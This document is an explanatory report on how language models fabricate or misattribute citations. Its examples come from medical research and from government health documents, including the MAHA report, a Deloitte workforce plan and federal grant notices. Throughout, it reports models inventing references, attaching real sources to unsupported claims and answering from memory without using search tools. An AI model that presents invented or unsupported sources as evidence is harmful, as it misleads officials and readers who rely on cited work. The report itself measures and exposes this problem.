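Much of the gap probably comes from the references that the *Lancet* audit left out. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the researchers excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. Invented references are likely to be common in that group, because a paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others. If slightly more than 1% of the excluded references were invented, that would be enough to close the gap.

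The *Lancet* audit also counted a reference as fabricated only when the evidence was strong. Its precision, the share of flagged references that were in fact fabricated, was 91%. *Practical Neurology* notes that the researchers did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software caught. The true number is therefore probably higher than 4,046, by an unknown amount.

The larger estimate, by contrast, could be too high, because the unmatched share would also rise if authors began citing more foreign-language journals or very recent papers that the databases had not yet listed. The researchers checked many unmatched references by hand and regard their total as conservative, because their matching method allowed for spelling and formatting errors. Their data end in August 2025, so they projected the last four months of the total.

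*Testing Our Foundations* reports hand-verified hallucinated references in 2.3% of the 2026 papers at a large computing education conference, or about one paper in 43. That is six times the rate in the *Lancet* audit, even though the definition required demonstrably false details. The fields differ, and computing researchers may use language models more than doctors do, but the gap is another sign that the audit's count is low.

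Both large studies miss references that combine a real title with invented co-authors, the most common defect in Topaz and colleagues' verifiable references. The two studies also miss real papers that don't support the sentence citing them.

An invented title can become harder to detect as more people cite it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* accepts a title as valid if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. This helps avoid flagging obscure but real reports, but it also means that an invented reference passes if three authors copy it. The *Lancet* audit also relied on Google Scholar, so it may have the same weakness. Since 2024, there has been a steep rise in the share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations in other papers.

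As Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, neither study proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Companies that sell fraudulent papers also invent references, and the *Lancet* researchers say the increase may also be partly due to changes in which journals the archive includes. The evidence implicating language models is circumstantial but fairly strong. Both studies found the sharpest rise from mid-2024, about when papers drafted with the new tools would have reached print. On arXiv, fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

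### How often people got references wrong before

Medical authors also make citation errors without language models. *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS* (Mohta, 2008) checked 106 references from one issue of a children's surgery journal and found errors in 29 (about 27%), mostly in authors' names. By comparison, 48% of the models' verifiable references had wrong author lists. The journal sample is small, and the errors differ in kind. People typically misspell a co-author's name, whereas a model may list someone who had nothing to do with the paper.

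Misreporting what a source says is a more serious problem. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 cases in which a medical text cited a source for a claim. The source did not properly support the claim in 16.9% of cases. In 8.0% of all cases, the error was major, meaning that the text seriously misrepresented the source. The studies varied widely, so the exact averages are somewhat uncertain.

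The total is lower than the figure of about a quarter in the same two researchers' 2015 review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, because the newer analysis accounts for papers often citing a reference more than once, which gives a larger denominator. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the older studies, the rate was 17.0%. They found no improvement in accuracy over the decades, and nearly all the material predates the wide use of language models.

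Some references were also entirely invented, though these seem to have been rare. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

Even by the higher estimate, only 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated in 2025. Major misquotation, an older problem in published medicine, was about 30 times as common, at 8.0%. The first rate counts references and the second counts each use of a reference, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Fabricated references are increasing quickly, though, while misquotation is not.

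Published work on citation errors can contain errors of its own. The abstract of Linardon and colleagues' paper gives the share of real references on body dysmorphic disorder that were accurate as 59%, but the results section gives it as 29% (10 out of 34). Retraction Watch reported the *Lancet* audit's count of 4,046 fabricated references as 4,406.

### Copying references from a real paper

A policy writer who never uses a language model can still publish an invented reference by copying it from a journal article. Suppose the writer of the county's briefing copies 40 references from recent papers in PubMed Central. The chance that at least one is invented is about 0.5% at the rate implied by the *Lancet* audit, and about 10% at the higher estimate. If the writer also copies the 40 claims those references are cited for, about three of the claims are likely to seriously misrepresent their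 source.

The risk of encountering fabricated references is greater in some of the sources that policy writers like to use. SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law, has an estimated rate of 1.91%, seven times that of PubMed Central. In the *Lancet* audit, fabrication was 57% more common in review articles than in other papers. Reviews are convenient to copy from because they gather the literature on a question in one place. Papers from respected institutions can also contain fabricated references. Retraction Watch had earlier reported at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends.

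Fabricated references in published papers can be convincing. The *Lancet* researchers found a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. According to CIDRAP, each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024. A famous author's name doesn't show that a reference is real, because *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that when invented references credited identifiable scientists, those scientists tended to be prominent.

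The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's researchers works, reports that other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so a writer who opens one will usually see no warning.

For now, fabricated references may spread more through people copying them from papers than through models reproducing them. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference. The models almost never reproduced that reference and usually invented a different one. But many of the models probably finished training before those papers came out, and a model that searches the web could find the papers and copy the references from them.

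Searching for the title of a fabricated reference may not expose it, since Google Scholar can list a work solely because other papers have cited it. The writer needs to find the work itself and read enough of it to know whether it supports the claim.

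## What web search and document retrieval fix, and what they leave

All the major developers now offer models that search the web before answering. These systems invent papers much less often than models working from memory, but they still make mistakes, such as citing a real paper for a finding it doesn't contain.

### From question to citation

Suppose the official writing the county's briefing asks a search-based system how much home nursing visits cut heart failure readmissions. The model turns the question into search queries, and a search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts. Software opens some of the pages and copies passages into the model's input. The model then drafts an answer in which each claim has a link. In some systems, software attaches the address of the page that supplied the passage, while in others the model writes the address or PubMed number and can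 get it wrong.

| Step | What can go wrong | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The model doesn't search, or the search finds the wrong document | The results cover a similarly named scheme in another state |
| Reading | The model misreads the passage | The 30% cut held only for patients over 80, but the draft applies it to everyone |
| Drafting | The model attaches a real source to a claim it doesn't support | The 30% figure comes from memory, and the cited page about home visits gives no figure |
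| Linking | The model composes the link from memory | The link starts with a real hospital's address and ends with a page that never existed |

A model with a search tool doesn't always use it. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three openly available models access to ten biomedical tools, including PubMed, and asked them about unsolved research questions. DeepSeek-V4 used none of the tools in 31.3% of its responses. On a harder set of questions, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 both skipped the tools more than 60% of the time, either declining to answer or answering from memory.

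Models also misreport studies that do exist. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* examined drafts of an update to a lymphoma guideline. GPT took the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies. Both GPT and Gemini tended to overstate the evidence, often describing modest effects as "practice-changing".

Deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report, can also add errors by mixing up source numbers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies a system in which several research agents each send a short note to the agent that writes the report. Most notes have their own numbered source list, so source 3 in one note may be a different document from source 3 in another. The writing agent also receives a separately numbered list of all the links the other agents checked. The instructions for the study's human reviewers include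 a warning not to confuse these numbers, and a model could easily make that mistake.

### How many links lead nowhere

Retrieval should prevent invented links, because the model has just received real ones. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. One test used answers that ten systems had already given to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight of the systems searched before answering, and two were deep research agents. For the other test, they gave three models questions from a set of 2,177 that experts had written in 32 fields, and collected 168,021 links.

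The paper lists 53,090 links for the first test, but its figures for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the original dataset, including the 13 that the researchers left out.

Software tried to open each link. If the page didn't load, the software looked for its address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy from any date meant that the page had once existed, so the researchers called the link stale. If there was no copy, they called the link hallucinated:

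invented links = links that lead nowhere − links that lead nowhere but have an archived copy

| System | Links | Lead nowhere | Apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
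| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across the two deep research agents, 10.7% of links were invented, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems, but this difference reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general. Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links, and the rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than the average for the simpler systems. The gap between the two agents is even larger per report. Gemini's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, about 15 of them apparently invented, while OpenAI's gave 41, with one or two apparently invented.

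Four of the OpenAI models had no stale links, so none of their failed links had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models may have written addresses without relying on search results. The evidence is limited because each model had only about 18 to 35 failed links.

On the second test's healthcare and medicine questions, 5.3% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro did not lead to a page, compared with 7.1% from GPT-5.1 and 17.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 did slightly better in this field than its average of 8.5% across all fields, while Claude did much worse than its average of 9.4%. Rao and colleagues nevertheless describe medicine as a problem for all three models.

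The researchers took the medical links from the search tools' own records, so many of the dead ones may have led to real pages that have since gone offline. The medical figures therefore don't measure how often links are invented. Rao and colleagues point out that medical pages often move or disappear as guidelines change and organisations rebuild their websites. A dead link to a real guideline is a nuisance for a policy writer, but the guideline still exists.

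An archive also can't prove that a page never existed. The Wayback Machine doesn't save everything, so the test counts a real page as invented if the archive missed it. This could easily happen to a county's evaluation that was online for only a few months. The test can also count an invented address as real, because some websites display a page for any address and the archive may have saved that page. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive raise the rates, so they are better read as approximate.

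Many publishers' websites block automated visitors, so the researchers didn't count a link as failed if the site returned a "forbidden" error. When they opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 99.7% led to working sites, but most of the pages were behind a paywall or another block. The researchers could therefore confirm that a site was running, but not always that it contained the cited article.

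### A tool for checking links

Rao and colleagues turned this test into a short program called urlhealth, which a model can run on its own links. The program labels each link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can then replace the bad ones. The researchers tried it on 435 of the expert questions.

| Model | Links that led nowhere without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
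| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All three rates fell below 1%. But the paper's more detailed results list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented and another 0.6% as dead. Those percentages cover every link the model proposed, so they may include some that it later dropped. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or blocked access.

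The link-checking tool only flags failed links, and the model has to fix them. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, ran the check but kept proposing flagged links, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of links still failed, and 48 invented links remained. Software could avoid this by deleting failed links automatically.

When the tool flags a link, a stronger model could replace it with a page that doesn't support the claim. This error would be harder to notice, because any live page on the same subject will pass the check. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the pages supported the claims.

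### Whether the source supports the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's intended use. A working link shows only that the source exists.

Wu and colleagues' SourceCheckup system, published in 2025, compares the medical statements in a model's answer with the sources it cites. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time, while those with retrieval didn't invent links. But *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that even with retrieval, valid links didn't guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer.

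Jeong measured the size of this gap in 4,863 citations from the three models. Only 0.7% of the citations had an identifier that led to no record. (GLM-5.1 did much worse, at about 15%, mostly because it invented clinical trial numbers.) A language model then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged whether it supported the claim:

| Verdict | Share of 4,649 real citations |
|---|---|
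| Supports the claim | 37.4% |
| Partly supports it | 46.7% |
| Doesn't support it | 15.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a second judge, put the unsupported share at 10.6%. In a small check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the models did and often disagreed with them. The exact rate is uncertain, but by either judge's figure, unsupported citations were far more common than invented ones.

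Some of these failures are just wrong PubMed IDs. One model wrote that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and gave an ID that belongs to an eye study. The 91% figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text, so a reader who searched for the trial could still find the evidence.

Newer models also seem to make this error often. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin and colleagues in which three models with web search wrote 270 cardiology reviews. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the faulty references, or fewer than two in every thousand references overall, were pure fabrications. In 77% of the faulty ones, the PubMed number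 was valid but belonged to a different article.

Without web search, Opus 4.8 fabricated 21.3% of the references it supplied in Topaz and colleagues' test. The tasks were different, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. Yesil Science describes the remaining errors as real papers cited for claims they don't contain. A wrong PubMed number doesn't show that a paper was miscited in this way, because the title next to it may still belong to the right paper.

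Deep research agents have done worse in at least one test of whether cited sources support the claims attached to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research and write cited reports on 130 general research questions. Software extracted each cited claim and opened the link. A language model then judged whether the page was about the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in it. The table shows five of the models.

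| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When the models searched more, their sources supported a smaller share of their claims. When the researchers allowed GPT-5.4 only two tool calls (such as searching or opening a page), its sources supported 78.6% of the claims. The rate fell to 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. For Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with two calls to 57.9% with 150. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models are more likely to mix up facts from different sources when they have more material to combine.

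The scoring rules may make these results look worse than they are. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link, even those it wasn't cited to support. A claim also fails if the judge is uncertain. At least when judging relevance, the judge received only 5,000 characters of the page, so it could miss evidence further down a long document.

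Rates are much higher on other tests. Some of the questions came from DeepResearch Bench, which Rao and colleagues also used. It has its own test of whether pages support claims, and they report that systems scored between 78% and 94% on it. The models and scoring rules differ, so we don't know whether deep research citations typically fail one time in ten or one time in two.

*Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament and Isolated Meniscal Injuries?* reports that Gemini cited 25 PubMed articles, with links, in its answers about knee injuries. Of these, 23 supported what Gemini had written, one didn't, and one offered only as a hypothesis what Gemini presented as a finding. The test had only 11 questions, so it is weak evidence about health topics in general.

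A model may not have taken a claim from the document it cites, even if that document supports the claim. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues, in which models wrote up to 57% of cited claims from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. If the remembered claim is false, the model may still find a page that seems to support it.

### Retracted papers

A source can exist and support the claim but still be unusable because the journal has retracted it. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three models which study had reached each paper's conclusion.

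ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 47 of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. (One passage in the paper gives 53 instead of 69.) About 27 answers from ChatGPT and 37 from Grok therefore relied on a retracted paper without a warning. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented papers in 82 of its 93 answers.

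The questions came close to identifying the retracted papers, so the results don't show how often such papers appear in ordinary answers. The models also date from early 2025. Still, a model may find a paper without mentioning that the journal has retracted it. When Yao and colleagues asked about 20 papers that were still valid, none of the models wrongly called one retracted.

Retrieval helps identify a retracted paper only if the page the model reads carries the retraction notice. A copy on an author's website may lack it, so a checker should look at the journal's page or the PubMed record.

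### Letting software insert the record

A model connected to a reliable database can still give wrong authors and identifiers. It receives the database record as text and then writes the reference out again, so it may drop or change details. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a system in which the model only chooses the record and software copies it into the reference list.

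The model searches DBLP, a database of computing papers, and picks a match. It sends the record's identifier to a program, which fetches the full entry and saves it to a file. The entry never passes through the model, so the model can't alter an author's name or make up a page number.

Szeider tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asking it to find each paper and produce a complete reference. The table shows averages over three runs.

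| Result | Web search only | Database, model retypes the record | Database, software inserts the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

When the model retyped records, it often left out the DOI, volume or page numbers, but it didn't introduce false details. With web search alone, it sometimes did, for example by changing the name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. Inserting the records directly eliminated both problems.

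It made no real difference to how often the model chose the wrong paper. In those cases, the software inserted a reference to the wrong work that would pass any check of its title, authors and identifier. Some descriptions fitted several papers, and in normal use the model could ask which one the user meant.

The same method could work with PubMed, but it would help less with the many policy sources that no database lists.

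### Does retrieval solve the problem?

Retrieval greatly reduces fabricated references, and inserting references directly from a database can prevent them where a good one exists. But in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi and colleagues found rates of hallucinated references from 2.9% to 36.8% across six medical AI research systems, so an official can't assume that a tool made for medical research has a low rate.

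An invented paper can't support anything, so replacing invented papers with real ones that support the claims even half the time is an improvement. Others argue that retrieval merely turns fabricated references into unsupported citations. But none of these studies shows that retrieval makes support worse overall, because none compares how well the same model's sources support its claims with and without search.

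People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas found that medical texts seriously misrepresented the source in 8.0% of cases. In the closest comparison for models, Jeong found that 10.6% to 15.9% of citations gave the claim no support. The two studies define errors differently, but on these numbers the models were somewhat worse than human authors.

The pessimists have a stronger point about detection. Suppose the county's briefing has 40 references. An official can search for invented papers in 40 minutes, at a minute per title, but reading the relevant passage in each source, at 15 minutes each, takes ten hours. Near a deadline, the official will probably do only the 40-minute check, which finds little when the model has used web search. Jeong also suggests that readers are more likely to trust a citation when its link works, although the study didn't test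 this.

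## How the errors reached government health documents, and what followed

Searching for each cited title would have caught the worst errors in the three best-documented health cases, though it catches few errors when a model has used the web. In all three cases, someone outside the responsible organisation checked the citations, and only after publication.

### The White House report on children's health

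In May 2025 the presidential Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report on chronic disease in American children. President Trump had ordered the report, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. led the commission of Cabinet officials and government scientists. The administration described the report as a "clear, evidence-based foundation" for action, according to The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025). Reporters received an early copy without citations, but a fuller version had 522 footnotes.

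A week after the MAHA report was published, the news outlet NOTUS reported that some of the cited studies did not exist. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) reports at least seven faulty citations. Four had titles that match no paper, and the other three were to real papers whose findings the MAHA report mischaracterised.

One footnote credited Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, with an article on how American teenagers' mental health and drug use changed during the pandemic. Keyes had not written a paper with the cited title. A search for the title found nothing, the DOI led to an error page, and the volume and issue given for *JAMA Pediatrics* led to a different article by other people.

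Other footnotes misstated real works. Thirumagal Kanagasabai, the lead author on a paper about sleep and insulin, found that its footnote named the wrong journal, included a co-author who had not worked on it, and omitted one who had. Another footnote presented an opinion piece on drug advertising as a 2005 study in *The Lancet*. The piece was by a different author and had appeared in a different journal five years earlier.

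The report also contained a conflation that no title search would have caught. It blamed the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which came out in 2013, for a 40-fold rise in diagnoses of ADHD and bipolar disorder among children between 1994 and 2003. The New York Times pointed out that the figure seems to come from a 2007 study of bipolar disorder alone. The report therefore confused two editions of the manual and applied a finding about one condition to two.

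There is strong evidence that somebody used a language model. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* article, describes links containing "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT sometimes leaves in its output. One marker was attached to a real *New York Times* article about baby formula, and neither the *Post* nor Tuquero connected a marker to any of the invented studies. The markers show where those links came from but don't prove that ChatGPT invented the studies, although it is reasonable to suspect that it did.

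Tech Policy Press reports that the *Post* found markers in dozens of footnotes. The reprinted article gives no such count, but it does report that at least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, so the later account may have merged two findings.

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt attributed the problems to "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department. A department spokeswoman called the errors minor and did not answer when asked where the invented references came from. The White House began uploading corrected versions on the day of the NOTUS story and continued into the night. It replaced the invented references with real ones and reworded some sentences that had relied on them, but it did not withdraw the report. Georges Benjamin, who led the American Public Health Association, said the report should be "junked".

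### Deloitte's workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador is short of nurses and doctors. Its previous government paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a Health Human Resources Plan, which the health department published in May 2025. The 526-page plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring, according to CTV News' *N.L. government pledges strict review on AI use*. It has more than 100 recommendations for particular occupations.

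In November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false or could not be traced (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). It had searched for the articles and contacted people the plan named as authors. Two months earlier, Canada's public broadcaster had found similar citations in the province's education plan, which gave the outlet reason to check.

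Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, was supposedly a co-author of "The cost-effectiveness of a rural retention program for registered nurses in Canada". The plan used this article to support a claim that paying staff to stay has "inherent cost savings". MacLeod's team had studied rural nursing but had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

The plan cited another invented article for its claim that local recruitment is "typically the most cost-effective strategy". Gail Tomblin Murphy, one of the article's supposed authors, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors, including on the economics of recruitment.

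These references are harder to doubt than ones with invented names. An official who looked up either woman would have found a real expert in the right field. Only a search for the article or an email to its supposed author would have exposed the problem. The reference that Niimi examined also combined real names with an invented title.

A third false citation was to an article on stress among respiratory therapists during the pandemic. Its link opened a different article in the cited journal, and the journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the one cited. The fourth false citation supported a claim about virtual care.

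The province first asked Deloitte to check its own work. Deloitte accepted that the four citations were wrong and promised a full review of the rest, as reported in The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. A few days later, the firm gave the clearest evidence of AI use in any of the three cases. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes the firm as saying that AI was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" but did not write the plan. Deloitte added that it was correcting those citations and stood by its recommendations.

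The consequences for the firm have been slight. A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which at first agreed to investigate. In May 2026 it told Bruce that it had no jurisdiction, because the government's contract was with Deloitte Inc., the consulting business, and the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* describes this decision and mentions no refund. In late 2025, neither the government nor Deloitte had answered questions about a refund, according to The Independent's *PCs to review A.I. use in government-commissioned reports*.

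The affair led the province to change its policy on disclosing AI use in public procurement. According to Ricochet, The Independent obtained internal emails showing that officials had involved Deloitte in drafting the government's press statement and that the firm had asked for a small edit. The health minister rejected the resulting text and wrote another. The department said it had consulted Deloitte only about the timetable for the review.

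A civil servant might have faced more serious consequences. Shepherd, a public administration specialist at Carleton University, said in Medicine Hat News (2025) that a federal employee who submitted work based on false evidence would at least face a reprimand.

### The teen pregnancy prevention notices

On 23 June 2026 the US health department published two notices inviting organisations to apply for teen pregnancy prevention grants. One covered grants for copying proven programmes, which were the larger group, and the other covered grants for testing new approaches. Both required applicants to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how the body works when it is healthy. Three days later, the department cancelled nearly all the existing grants, which had been due to run until 2028.

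Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles that the notices cited in their discussion of body literacy and could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be "completely made up". The other three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals.

The real articles, once found, didn't support the department's claims. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the department cited an article for a statement about teenagers' sexual decisions, but the closest real article was about infection rates among adults with several partners. For the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, the department cited a review of fertility-based family planning. Correcting only the journal names would have left these claims unsupported.

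In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions". In its subheading, Crosscheck reports less cautiously that he found the department "built" its policy on nonexistent citations. Crosscheck also attributes a description of the grant programme to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the opinion shows that it came from a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit.

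Evidence of AI use is weaker here than in the other two cases. The judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but the opinion doesn't mention a chatbot marker or an admission. The judge inferred AI use from the pattern of errors, which does resemble what models produce. Talmor was also working for the plaintiffs, but anyone can repeat her searches, and the judge described the plaintiffs' evidence as unrebutted.

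### What the court decided

The plaintiffs sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions and allows a court to set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency can lose under this standard if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it, or gave one so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

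An agency may choose a policy that a judge thinks unwise, as long as the choice is reasonable and the agency has reasonably explained it. A false citation therefore doesn't automatically make a policy unlawful, but it matters if removing the citation leaves the agency without a reasonable explanation, or with one that contradicts the evidence.

On 19 August 2026 the court held that the department's new policy was likely to fail this test. The false citations were a small part of the reasoning, and the judge discussed them in a single paragraph of a 61-page opinion. The main grounds were these:

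- **Vague rules.** The department required applicants to avoid "normalizing" teenage sexual activity, along with "gender ideology" and diversity policies, but did not define the terms. Applicants could not tell how to comply.
- **Abstinence.** The notices required abstinence education without addressing the evidence that programmes limited to it don't generally work. Congress had also set aside a separate $35 million for such education, which suggested that it did not intend the whole programme to consist of it.
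- **Body literacy.** The department itself acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching it. On the evidence so far, no existing pregnancy prevention programme centred on it and met the other new requirements, so there was apparently nothing proven to copy.
- **Unexplained changes.** The department had dropped its evidence review, cut the grant period from five years to two and given bonus points to newcomers, without acknowledging how much it was changing or giving reasons.

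The court would very likely have ruled the same way if all seven references had been accurate but just as irrelevant. The invented ones only made the lack of evidence more obvious.

The standard also limits what an agency can fix later. Courts consider the reasons an agency gave when it acted, and disregard better ones its lawyers think of afterwards. At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that not all teaching under the grants had to cover abstinence or body literacy. The judge rejected this because the notices required both. An agency that replaced its invented studies with real ones after being sued would probably meet the same objection. It could still issue a new notice with a better explanation.

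*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted only part of what the plaintiffs requested. It bars the department from implementing the policy, including through the two notices, until the court reaches a final decision. The judge did not restore the cancelled grants, because only the Court of Federal Claims may have the power to do that. The three plaintiffs that had lost grants can compete for new funding on the old terms, but they received no money immediately.

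The lawsuit has not produced a final ruling. According to Crosscheck, the department had not filed a notice of appeal by 1 September. On 2 September, the plaintiffs asked the court to order funds to be held, presumably so that the year's money would still be available if they won. The latest filing in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker (2026) is the final written argument on that request, dated 16 September, and the tracker lists no decision on the request.

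*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a May 2026 ruling in a separate case that bears on who is responsible when a model makes a mistake. Government staff had given ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants, asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and used its answers to cancel more than 1,400. When the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's reasoning, the court held that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The case was about discrimination and free speech, so it doesn't settle what happens when a model invents evidence, but it does suggest that an agency would struggle to blame the software.

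### Withdrawal and refunds elsewhere

In two other cases, the response went beyond correcting the text. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated, Tech Policy Press reported. In Australia, Deloitte repaid part of its fee for a government report on the welfare system after a researcher found references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, puts the report's price at $290,000. Deloitte disclosed in the revised version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models, but maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed.

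### Were the errors minor?

The White House, Deloitte and the Newfoundland health department all argued that the false citations did not affect the substance of their documents. They could be right, since a true statement remains true even when its citation is invented. Keyes, whose name was on one of the invented studies, confirmed that her real research had found rising rates of depression and anxiety among adolescents, as the White House report claimed.

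One way to test the argument is to remove the false source and see what the writer can still say. Readers can do this for several claims by comparing the wording before and after the White House's corrections, as compiled by Tuquero.

| Claim with an invented source | Claim after the correction | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| About 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% reported depressive symptoms | A 2024 report by KFF, a health policy research group, gives 21% and 17% | The figures, approximately |
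| Antidepressant advertising aimed at teenagers uses vague lists of symptoms and leads parents to make inappropriate requests | Advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" of psychiatric drugs by adolescents | A weaker and more general claim, supported by a study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
| An estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases are "overprescribed" | "There is evidence of overprescription" of oral corticosteroids for mild asthma | The general point, without the figure |

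The invented study cited for the asthma claim named Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung disease, as its first author. Farber told NOTUS that the claim was an "overgeneralization" of his research. A real 2017 article with Farber as first author replaced the invented study in the footnotes, but the 25–40% estimate disappeared from the text. The new sentence would be true whether doctors overprescribed in 2% of mild cases or in 40%, a difference that matters to a health department deciding whether to spend money on the problem.

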